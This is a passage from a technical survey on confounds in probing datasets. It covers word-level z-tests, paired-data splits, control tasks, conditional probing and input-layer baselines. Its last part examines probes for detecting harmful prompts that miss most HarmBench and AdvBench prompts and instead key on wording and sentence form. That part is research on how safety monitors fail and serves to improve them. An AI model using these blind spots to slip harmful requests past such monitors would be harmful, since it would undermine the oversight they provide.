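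The strongest hint that flags are related to generalization comes from a filtered version of SNLI. Other researchers had found that models generalize better after training on "ambiguous" examples, selected by how a model's predictions behave during training. Gardner and colleagues compared a balanced sample of these examples with a random sample of the same size and found many fewer flagged words in the ambiguous sample. Because the samples were the same size, lower statistical power doesn't explain the difference. But the ambiguous examples also differ in other ways, such as difficulty, so the better generalization may not be due to the words.

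### Word pairs and longer phrases

Single-word tests miss any cue that depends on a combination of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a sentiment dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label. If every phrase occurred 100 times, each word would still have a $z$ of 0, but each two-word phrase would have a $z$ of 10 for its label. A classifier could memorize the four phrases and label every example correctly without learning what "not" does. It would fail on "not very good", because "very good" was always positive in training.

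The formula for $z$ applies unchanged to pairs of adjacent words (bigrams) and to longer sequences (n-grams), with $n$ now counting occurrences of the phrase. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 25 million ordered pairs, although only a small fraction will occur in any dataset. The Bonferroni threshold is 4.9 with 50,000 distinct phrases and 5.3 with 500,000, modest increases over the 4.4 for single words. Rarity is the greater problem. A phrase that always has the same label needs 24 or 29 occurrences to reach these thresholds, and most phrases have fewer.

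Dropping rare phrases before looking at the labels reduces the number of tests, and those phrases could never be flagged anyway. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary because overlapping phrases, such as "not bad" and "not bad at", share most of their occurrences. An auditor who wants a list of phrases to inspect, rather than proof about each one, can control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among the flagged phrases) instead of the chance of any false alarm.

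The method also works for features other than single words. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) computed $z$ for bigrams, hypothesis length, the ratio of the two sentences' lengths, their word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. The overlap feature covers the cue behind the failures on HANS, which testing single words could not have revealed.

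### Minimal pairs

Builders of probing datasets often try to avoid word-level cues by writing minimal pairs, pairs of texts that differ in a few words and have opposite labels. For example, they might pair "Lisbon is in Portugal" with "Lisbon is in Kenya". The shared words "Lisbon", "is" and "in" each occur once with each label, so their $z$ is exactly 0 however many such pairs there are, and the test can flag only the words that the builders swapped.

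The z-test can also miss correlated words, because its formula assumes that occurrences are independent. In a minimal pair, the second occurrence of a shared word always has the opposite label to the first. Shared occurrences therefore increase $n$ but cannot contribute to the gap between the word's positive share and 50%. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times, of which 900 are shared occurrences in 450 pairs. The other 100 come from pairs in which only one text contains the word, and 80 of those texts are positive. The overall positive share is 53% and $z$ is 1.9, which looks harmless. Among the 100 informative cases alone, the share is 80% and $z$ is 6.0. McNemar's test is therefore the right one for paired data, because it counts only the pairs in which exactly one text contains the word.

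The choice of swapped words also affects what a classifier can learn. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an NLI example in which changing "eating" to "drinking" turns "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction. A naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by how its frequency differs between the classes, gives zero weight to every word that appears in both versions, including "two", even though changing "two" to "three" would also make the sentence false.

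RoBERTa was similarly narrow in Joshi and He's experiments. After training on 700 pairs whose edits inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions but 67.8% on pairs whose edits replaced words. A RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples scored 75.2% on the replacements. They also found that the crowd-written edits had made SNLI's negation and overlap biases worse, because the editors also had writing habits.

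The balance holds only when the dataset includes both halves of each pair. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise reviews and NLI examples just enough to change the label. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the revisions, and vice versa, but classifiers trained on both did nearly as well on each version as those trained on that version alone. This is expected if a shared word that leans positive in the originals leans negative in the revisions. An auditor should therefore test the exact set of examples on which the probe will train.

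Gardner and colleagues found the same pattern in edited film reviews. Every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews on their own deviated from balance about as much as the originals. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, by contrast, almost no words exceeded the threshold. For the median word in that set, the edits had changed the label 43% of the time. According to their analysis, changing the label half of the time removes the correlations from the edited set itself, provided that the label changes are unrelated to which words the editor touches. They consider that condition unrealistic for human editors and recommend monitoring the statistics as the edits come in.

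### Splitting paired data

Memorization can push scores below chance on minimal pairs, just as it can when examples with different labels share a passage. A random split often puts one example from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the test example is nearly identical to a training example with the opposite label.

When the training set contains 80% of the examples, about 80% of test examples have their partner in it. A classifier that always copied the partner's label, and guessed when there was no partner, would be right only 10% of the time. Real probes combine this memorization with any genuine signal they find, so they score above 10%.

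Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, ran into this problem with NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset. Each example has one version with the original passage and one in which a false answer replaces the correct one. Yen trained probes on 852 activations to detect whether the passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split. The activations at this layer evidently contained little information about the conflict to offset the memorization. With the corrected split, the best layers reached about 0.88.

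Inverting the first score and reporting a probe with 75.6% accuracy would be a mistake. The predictions are wrong because of how the data was split, and the inverted rule would be useless on a new example that has no partner in the training set. Yen also concludes that scores from such a split are unsuitable for choosing a layer.

The effect can occur without exact pairs. If a dataset has five true and five false statements about Peru, and the training set happens to include all five true ones and three false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned "statements about Peru are usually true" will get both wrong. A small dataset with exact balance within each topic has this problem, but large random samples from an unlimited supply would not.

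The remedy is to give every example a group identifier and split by group, both in a single train-test split and in cross-validation. A group should contain everything derived from the same original, including paraphrases and translations. If the dataset's builders balanced labels within topics, each topic may have to be a group. The text baselines should use the same split as the probe.

### How much balance is enough?

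Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that dataset builders cannot solve the problem by balancing more and more features. Balancing single words does not remove cues in pairs of words, as the four-phrase dataset shows. Also balancing the pairs would leave that dataset with no signal, since every phrase would have to occur equally often with both labels. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would force identical texts to have different labels, leaving nothing to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove all the shortcuts and keep enough of the task.

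They also think full balance would be undesirable. People rely on default assumptions when context is missing, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a fully balanced dataset would prevent a model from learning them. Gardner and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model should not need such defaults to show that it understands a sentence. The two sides disagree partly about whether the aim is a useful classifier or a strict test of language understanding.

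Correlations between labels and ever longer word combinations are a smaller concern for a probing dataset than they may seem, because a combination can inflate a held-out score only if it recurs across examples. In a set of statements about cities, "Lisbon" and "Portugal" may occur together only in a true statement, but memorizing this does not help a probe classify a held-out statement about Nairobi. A count-based test is most sensitive to combinations that recur often.

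Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether every single-word correlation is spurious. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also less likely to hold on new data, because it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism.

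Eisenstein also shows that real language could rarely meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. Suppose every sentence either states an adjective plainly or negates it, and writers use negation in 10% of both positive and negative sentences. Negation is then uninformative, but 90% of sentences with a word like "delicious" are positive. A dataset builder could balance the adjectives by negating 10% of the positive sentences and 90% of the negative ones, but then negation would predict the label. Negation and the adjectives are both uninformative only if half of the sentences in each class are negated, which is not how people write. Even then, the label would depend on both the adjective and whether it is negated, so a $z$ of 0 does not show that a word is irrelevant.

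*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from features, such as negation, on which the label depends. Gardner and colleagues' data contains an example of the second kind. They also tested verb-preposition pairs as predictors of whether a phrase like "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun. The test flagged "have" with "of", but they concede that this is not an artifact, because "of" almost never attaches to "have" in modern English.

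Eisenstein seems right that someone who knows the task must judge the flagged words. A practical rule is to replace the word in several examples and see whether the correct label changes. If the label stays the same, the word is a confound and the builder should balance it. If the label changes, as with "poison" in some harmful requests, the word is part of the concept, but a probe can still rely on it too much. It then makes more sense to keep the word and add examples that use it with the other label, such as a question about storing rat poison safely.

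### Running the test during construction

Wu and colleagues used the $z$-statistic to filter NLI examples written by a GPT-2 model they had trained for the task. They added the examples in batches, recomputed $z$ after each batch, and rejected new examples containing a feature already strongly associated with their label. A generator trained on SNLI reproduced that dataset's biases, and the filter rejected about 85% of its examples. The researchers therefore retrained the generator to avoid the flagged features.

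Training on one of the resulting datasets, which combined filtered original and generated examples, raised BERT's accuracy on the hard subset of SNLI from 80.3% to 82.8% but lowered its accuracy on the full test set from 90.5% to 88.1%. Training on the MultiNLI version raised accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%. These gains suggest that the flagged features contributed to the failures, though the new datasets were also 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the originals. The gain on HANS probably came more from filtering on overlap than from filtering on words.

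In *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) applied the word test while building a Japanese NLI dataset about time. They filled templates with names, verbs and dates, ran the test on the output, and changed the vocabulary and templates when a word correlated with a label. Nearly all words in the finished training set were below the threshold, while an existing English dataset on the same subject had many words above it.

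The test flagged no words, but this did not ensure good generalization. A large Japanese RoBERTa scored 97.0% on the kinds of temporal reasoning in its training set but only 44.5% on more complex kinds missing from it. It tended to give a new problem the label of the most similar training problem, even where an added negation changed the answer. However, the same model scored 96.7% on unseen date formats after training on a few simpler ones. Sugimoto and colleagues ran the test before training any model, and the later results show how little one can infer from the absence of flagged words about generalization to new sentence patterns.

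## Grammar probes and the word-identity baseline

Most words have a usual part of speech. "Copper" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that has memorized the word's usual tag can label it correctly without using the rest of the sentence. Word identity is therefore a confound for a probe meant to detect grammar, and from 2018 onwards researchers developed several baselines to measure it. The same baselines are useful for probes of truth or harm, where individual words can also predict the label.

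### Length, word counts and averaged embeddings

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten tasks to test what a network's summary vector for a sentence contains. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from books. The researchers compared their probes with classifiers given only sentence length, TF-IDF word scores, or the average of the words' pretrained embeddings.

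One task was to predict whether a sentence's main verb was in the past or present tense. No main verb form appeared in both the training and test sets, but classifiers still reached 77.7% accuracy with TF-IDF scores and 89.1% with averaged embeddings, compared with 50% for guessing. The tense of the other verbs was usually enough to predict the answer, since the main verb had the sentence's majority tense in 95.2% of test sentences. A probe on a network trained to translate English into German scored 90.5%, only 1.4 points more than the averaged embeddings.

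The baselines were also a check on whether balancing had worked. Longer sentences tend to have deeper grammatical trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences to remove that correlation before testing for tree depth. Predicting depth from length alone then scored 18.1%, compared with 17.9% for always guessing the most common depth.

TF-IDF scored 38.0% on a task where half the sentences had one word swapped for an odd one, probably because no replacement word appeared as a replacement in both training and test sentences. A word that signalled a swap in training could therefore occur in the test set only as an ordinary word. The paper took the below-chance scores on this task as confirmation that superficial cues didn't give the odd word away, but with 10,000 test sentences, guessing would almost never fall 12 points below 50%.

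### Untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared part-of-speech probes with two baselines. The word-identity baseline gives each word its most common tag in the training data, and it tagged 89.9% of words correctly in newspaper text. The untrained-model baseline is a probe on a network with random weights. When trained on all the labelled data, this probe scored 93.8%, while a probe on a language model trained on 63 million sentences scored 96.9%.

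An untrained network preserves information about its input words, even though its random weights contain no knowledge of grammar. A random vector distinguishes each word, and the network mixes in information about the word's neighbours. The probe can then memorize which combinations go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman's results support this explanation. Their probes could identify neighbouring words better from untrained networks than from any trained one. When they cut the labelled data to 1%, the untrained network's score fell to 74.5%, below the word-identity baseline's 81.8%, while the language model's fell only to 94.8%.

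A probe trained on a small dataset also has little chance to memorize individual words, but pretrained embeddings let it generalize to similar words. With 1% of the data, a probe on the language model's embeddings alone scored 89.7%, compared with about 79% for random embeddings. Word counts alone are therefore not an adequate check for an auditor with a few hundred examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

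Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and uses the same tag wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

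They tested this on ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word embeddings. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was much better at memorizing but hardly better at tagging, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

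Selectivity also complicated the comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points) than one on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control task should be attributed to the probe alone, because the activations themselves may contain what the task requires. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on the control task's random tags, even though other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

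A larger problem for auditing a dataset is that randomizing the labels breaks their link to confounds as well as to the target concept. Shuffling the copper dataset's labels would stop length from predicting them. A probe that had learned only length would then fall from near-perfect accuracy to about 50%, so its selectivity would be high. Leung's sentiment probe, which needed only the input embeddings, had a selectivity of up to 0.73.

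A control can test for a confound if its labels preserve that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so position was a confound. One control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detected more than position.

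### Repeated items in edge-probing tests

An edge probe predicts the label of a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from the activations at those words alone. In "The Met is closing soon", the word "Met" is a noun, and a probe can get this right reliably only if the activation at "Met" also reflects its neighbours. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 common test sets from ten tasks for items that a classifier could solve by memory. They defined three heuristics:

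- **Exact memory** solves an item if the same words occur in the training set with only one label.
- **Frequency memory** chooses a label according to how often each one accompanied those words in training.
- **Uniform memory**, which served as a baseline, ignores these frequencies and gives the labels equal chances.

Exact memory solved 3.4% to 98.1% of the items, with a median of 45%. Frequency memory solved 0.1% to 65.4%, and uniform memory solved 1.4% to 67.9%.

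These shares don't quite fit the definitions. Frequency memory would also solve any item with a single training label, so its share should be at least as high as that of exact memory. But on part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text, the share was 42.0% for frequency memory and 97.1% for exact memory. The count for exact memory probably includes every item that occurs in training with the correct label, even if it also occurs with others.

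Ray Choudhury and Kalra then trained probes on BERT, RoBERTa and copies of both with random weights, and removed the solvable items from the test sets. The table gives accuracies for linear probes on BERT. The scores before removal are calculated from the scores after removal and the reported percentage drops.

| Test set | Solved by exact memory (%) | Pretrained, before → after (%) | Random weights, before → after (%) |
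|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 96.8 → 83.3 | 66.0 → 24.8 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 86.9 | 96.8 → 88.0 | 82.8 → 54.3 |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 68.9 → 64.5 | 66.3 → 63.1 |
| Type of grammatical link (Penn Treebank) | 62.2 | 86.6 → 78.6 | 52.6 → 33.6 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.4 | 56.2 → 55.1 | 22.6 → 22.4 |

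The random networks lost more accuracy than the pretrained ones on 11 of the 17 sets, which suggests that probes on random networks depend more on memory. But a high share of solvable items did not always lead to a large loss. When the task was to predict whether two words are linked, removing 68% of the items reduced both networks' accuracy by only about 5% to 6%. Neither dataset size nor the number of labels explained the difference between tasks. Tasks with a low share of solvable items had small losses, mostly because removing 3% of the items cannot change a score much.

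Earlier studies often found random networks nearly as good as pretrained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute this largely to memorizable test items, and argue that simple probes are adequate once these items are removed. Their results only partly support this. On part-of-speech tags, BERT led its random copy by 31 points before filtering and by 59 afterwards, so the two were not close even before filtering. The filter also makes a larger gap likely. If it removes every test item whose label appeared with the same words in training, a probe that relies on word identity has to fail on the remaining items, which make up less than 3% of this test set.

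Model rankings barely changed. BERT and RoBERTa swapped places on only one of the 16 sets whose original scores can be worked out, the task of predicting whether two words are linked. RoBERTa went from 0.2 points ahead to 0.5 behind. On the same task, the linear probe on pretrained RoBERTa went from 2.5 points ahead of the one on its random copy to 0.3 behind.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a text baseline's score from a probe's score can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose the task is to label words as nouns or verbs, with equal numbers of each. For 80% of the words, the word's identity determines its label. The other 20% are ambiguous, like "run", and are nouns half the time. Suppose also that the activations encode the correct label for the ambiguous words and nothing about the rest.

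| Input to the probe (invented) | Accuracy | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.0 |
| Word identity | 90% | 0.2 |
| Activations | 60% | 0.8 |
| Both | 100% | 0 |

The activations score 30 points below word identity, so simple subtraction would suggest that they add nothing. In fact they resolve exactly the cases that word identity leaves open. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this contribution by giving the baseline's features to both probes:

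1. Choose the baseline features, such as the word's embedding. For an audit of whole texts, these could include pooled embeddings, word counts, length and source.
2. Train a probe on these features, with zeros in place of the activations.
3. Train a second probe of the same type on the features and the activations together.
4. Subtract the first probe's held-out performance from the second's.

In the example, the gain is 10 points of accuracy, or 0.2 bits.

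The figure in bits is an estimate of usable information. For a family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones, the uncertainty about the label $Y$ given features $R$ is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right].$$

The contribution of activations $h$ beyond a baseline $B$ is then

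$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B,h).$$

Restricting the decoder to a family matters because activations contain no information that an unlimited decoder couldn't get from the full text. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but the original is far more useful to a reader without the key.

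In ELMo, subtracting the embedding baseline gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent gap between the layers therefore came from information that was already in the embeddings but was less accessible in the second layer. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the embeddings persisted into deep layers, although ordinary probing had suggested a decline.

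A positive gain does not rule out a confound, because the method accounts only for the features in the baseline. If the baseline contains word embeddings and the classes differ in word order, any use of word order counts as a gain. The baseline can also capture part of the target concept, as with words that legitimately indicate harm. In small datasets, adding thousands of activation values can cause overfitting, which may make the estimated gain negative even if the activations contain useful information.

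Gains are also hard to compare across datasets. Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed for the total weight the studies should receive. The conditional gain in explained variance fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on data with a different mix of noise. The most the input could have added beyond the baseline also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model therefore recovered about 95% of what was available in both cases, and the gain was smaller because the data were less informative.

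### Running an input-layer probe

The input-layer probe should use the mean embedding of all tokens in the text, even if the final probe will use only the last token. At layer 0, the last token's vector depends on that token alone. If every prompt ends with the same full stop or formatting marker, this vector is identical for all examples, and the probe will score exactly 0.5 AUROC no matter how confounded the text is.

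In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) probed both last-token activations and averaged layer-0 embeddings in Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o wrote pairs of short texts with similar sentence structure, only one of which expressed a concept such as ambition. For ambition, a last-token probe scored close to 50% at layer 0, 81% at layer 1 and 91% at layer 15, while a probe on averaged layer-0 embeddings scored 87%. Judging by the last-token scores alone, the embeddings would have seemed to contain almost no information about the label. Training probes on randomized labels, the usual control, did not reveal the problem either, because accuracy dropped to about 50% at every layer.

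Averaged embeddings and bag-of-words baselines both ignore word order, but they can give different results. Conneau and colleagues found that averaged embeddings were better than TF-IDF for predicting whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural (82.1% against 68.9%) and worse for predicting which of 1,000 words a sentence contained (91.6% against 97.8%).

Both are therefore worth running, along with a length-only classifier. An average keeps only some information about length. Conneau and colleagues could sort sentences into six length groups with 66.6% accuracy from averaged embeddings, compared with 100% from length itself. Averaging also dilutes a cue that occurs in only a small part of a long text. When Abdelwahab and colleagues moved from short texts to 32-sentence stories with ambition in only two sentences, the probe on averaged activations no longer tracked it. For long prompts,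 an auditor can average over each part separately.

The average should exclude padding and the start-of-text token. Each layer's probe should have its own regularization strength, chosen without using the test set.

### Reading accuracy by layer

If accuracy is high at layer 0 and stays flat, a linear classifier can predict the label from the words, so the probe's score is not evidence that the model computed anything further. As with any text baseline, this does not show that the dataset is faulty or that a probe at layer 20 uses the same cue. Once accuracy reaches 100%, it cannot rise even if later layers add information. Testing on examples that the layer-0 probe gets wrong makes any improvement at later layers easier to detect.

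A rising curve shows that the label becomes easier to read out after the input layer. The model may be working out the target concept, but mixing words with their context is enough to produce a rise. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, accuracy on a more detailed set of grammatical tags rose from 71.6% at the embeddings to 85.4% one layer up. Running the same probes on a randomly initialized copy of the model shows how much of the rise occurs without training.

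Another baseline is a probe on a different trained model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail that model's responses. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.866. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had only read the same prompts reached 0.72, because the prompts that caused derailment were also more ambiguous. The gap between the two probes may reflect something specific to the larger model, but the larger model may also just represent the prompts in more detail.

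Probe accuracy can also rise across layers because of a confound that the model computes from several words. If one author with a distinctive sentence structure wrote all the false statements in a dataset, deeper layers might make that structure easier to detect. The accuracy curve would then look the same as if the model were computing truth.

Choosing a late layer does not prevent a probe from using individual words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes identified a word's dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers of English models. Accuracy declined with depth, but less so in large decoder models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the ability to read out the input token partly recovered in later layers before declining again near the output.

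## Harmful-prompt probes and the n-gram baseline

People often use probes to detect harmful requests. Vocabulary is an obvious confound, because requests for bombs or malware contain words that ordinary requests don't. Wang and colleagues, whose probes performed much worse on harmful prompts from new collections, also measured how well words alone predict the label.

### The probes and their failure

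Wang and colleagues used seven collections of harmful prompts and four of harmless ones. Each dataset paired one harmful collection with one harmless one, with at most 500 prompts from each, and they held out 20% for testing. Two of the harmless collections were mostly instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), and the other two were factual questions (SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions). The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Its input was the last token's activation at the last layer of seven Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

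For the out-of-distribution test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The harmless test prompts came from Dolly and the harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the range of accuracies across the seven models.

| Harmful training prompts | Held out, same collections (%) | Dolly, harmless (%) | HarmBench, harmful (%) | AdvBench, harmful (%) |
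|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was malicious. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench and at least 99.8% of those in Alpaca and Dolly. The probes had therefore missed a distinction that the models could make.

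### Naive Bayes on n-grams

Wang and colleagues then trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same data. Naive Bayes compares how common each n-gram is in the two classes and adds up the evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}+\sum_w c_w(x)\,\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

Here $c_w(x)$ is the number of times n-gram $w$ occurs in prompt $x$, and $P(w\mid\text{harmful})$ is the share of $w$ among all n-grams in the harmful training prompts, slightly adjusted so that no share is zero. The method is "naive" because it treats the n-grams as independent within each class, although "how to" and "to make" often occur together.

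Suppose the classes are the same size, "how to" is 9 times as common in harmful prompts, "a bomb" is 20 times as common, and "to make" and "make a" are equally common in both. The odds that "How to make a bomb" is harmful are then $9\times20=180$ to 1. For "How to make a bread" they are still 9 to 1, because "a bread" never occurred in training and the classifier ignores it. A common opening phrase can therefore be enough to make the classifier flag a harmless request.

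Using single words and word pairs, the classifiers scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on held-out prompts, mostly above 0.95. The lower scores may mean little because some harmful collections are small. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 prompts, so when it is paired with 500 from Alpaca, always answering "harmless" would be right 83% of the time. But scores above 0.95 show that the words nearly determine the label.

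First-layer probes showed a similar problem. Trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, they scored 94% to 98% on held-out prompts but only 23% to 33% on AdvBench. Last-layer probes did somewhat better on AdvBench, at 34% to 43%, so the deeper layers added some information that transferred, but the scores were still low.

The 2025 paper reports the n-gram classifiers' accuracy only on held-out prompts from the training collections. Their results on HarmBench and AdvBench would help show whether the probes used the same cues. If the classifiers failed on the same prompts as the probes, the case for a shared shortcut would be stronger, but if they caught most of AdvBench, the probes' failure would need another explanation. Tsatsos writes that these classifiers also failed on new distributions, citing the conference version that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, but the 2025 paper contains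 no such result.

The probes may have used sentence form as a shortcut. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench consists of direct instructions, like most of Alpaca. A probe that treated questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would miss most of AdvBench. This can't be the whole explanation, since Dolly also contains many questions and the probes classified most of it as harmless. Repeating the out-of-distribution test with SimpleQA or NaturalQuestions as the harmless training class would show how much sentence form matters. Word-level tests on the original pairs could also have revealed the imbalance before training.

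### A shifted threshold or lost ranking?

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe flags at its default threshold. If every HarmBench prompt scored just below the threshold and every harmless prompt scored far below it, accuracy would be 0% but AUROC would be 1, and a lower threshold would separate the two sets perfectly. The accuracies alone don't show whether the probe only needs a new threshold or no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

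The Dolly results help because they give each probe's false alarm rate on harmless prompts from a new source. Seven models, two training sets and two harmful test sets make 28 comparisons. In 14 of them, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly. For example, the ForbiddenQuestions probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly, 1.2% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench. A shifted threshold would lower all these shares but would not normally reverse their order, so these probes probably also failed to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

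Other probes could still partly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The BeaverTailsEval probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 14.0% of Dolly. If the scores in each set follow Gaussian distributions of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.73, compared with 0.24 for the Gemma probe on AdvBench. Both estimates are rough because each comes from a single threshold. Dolly may also be harder to separate from harmful prompts than Alpaca is.

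The threshold seems to explain part of the difference between the two training sets, because in all seven models the ForbiddenQuestions probe flagged less of Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench than the BeaverTailsEval probe did.

Later work shows that probes can rank HarmBench prompts well without training on them. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested probes on 13 safety benchmarks, each time leaving one dataset out of training. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B ranked HarmBench prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.81. The AUROC rose to about 0.91 when they appended an instruction to classify the input and took the activation at the end of that instruction. Across datasets, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped Llama and Gemma probes about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". These gains fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the models recognized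 harm when asked. However, David and Fomin also trained on many more sources and used an earlier layer, so their higher scores don't show that the threshold caused the earlier failure.

### Harmless rewrites that keep the pattern

The best evidence that Wang and colleagues' probes used a shortcut comes from changing the prompts. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original phrasing while keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows accuracies for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless class. Probes should classify both the rewrites and their paraphrases as harmless.

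| Model | Harmful collection | Original data (%) | Rewrites (%) | Paraphrased rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

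Across four harmful collections and two harmless ones, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites, which removed the harm but kept most of the wording. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewrites, so the problem wasn't specific to support vector machines. Unlike the n-gram scores, these false alarms show how the probes themselves respond to such prompts.

Some of the rewrites may be nonsense rather than clearly harmless requests, because Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to use similar-sounding replacements, and one of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Many of the rewrites also seem to derive from prompts in the probes' training data. HarmBench has 200 prompts, so a 20% test split would contain 40, and an accuracy of 24.5% is impossible with 40 prompts unless it is an average over several runs. If Wang and colleagues tested rewrites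 of all 200, most would be near-copies of training prompts labelled harmful, and a probe that had merely memorized those prompts would flag the rewrites too. Rewriting only held-out prompts would avoid this problem.

The paraphrase results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues take the recovery as confirmation that the probes depend on instructional phrasing. But paraphrasing also makes the text less like the harmful training prompts in general, and the earlier tests showed that these probes classify most unfamiliar text as harmless, whether or not it is. The natural control is to paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way, since a probe that detects harm should still flag them.

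The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". This suggests that the probes relied on alarming words as well as sentence patterns, although a badly placed threshold could again explain some of the false alarms.

### Toxicity: a strong baseline and a better probe

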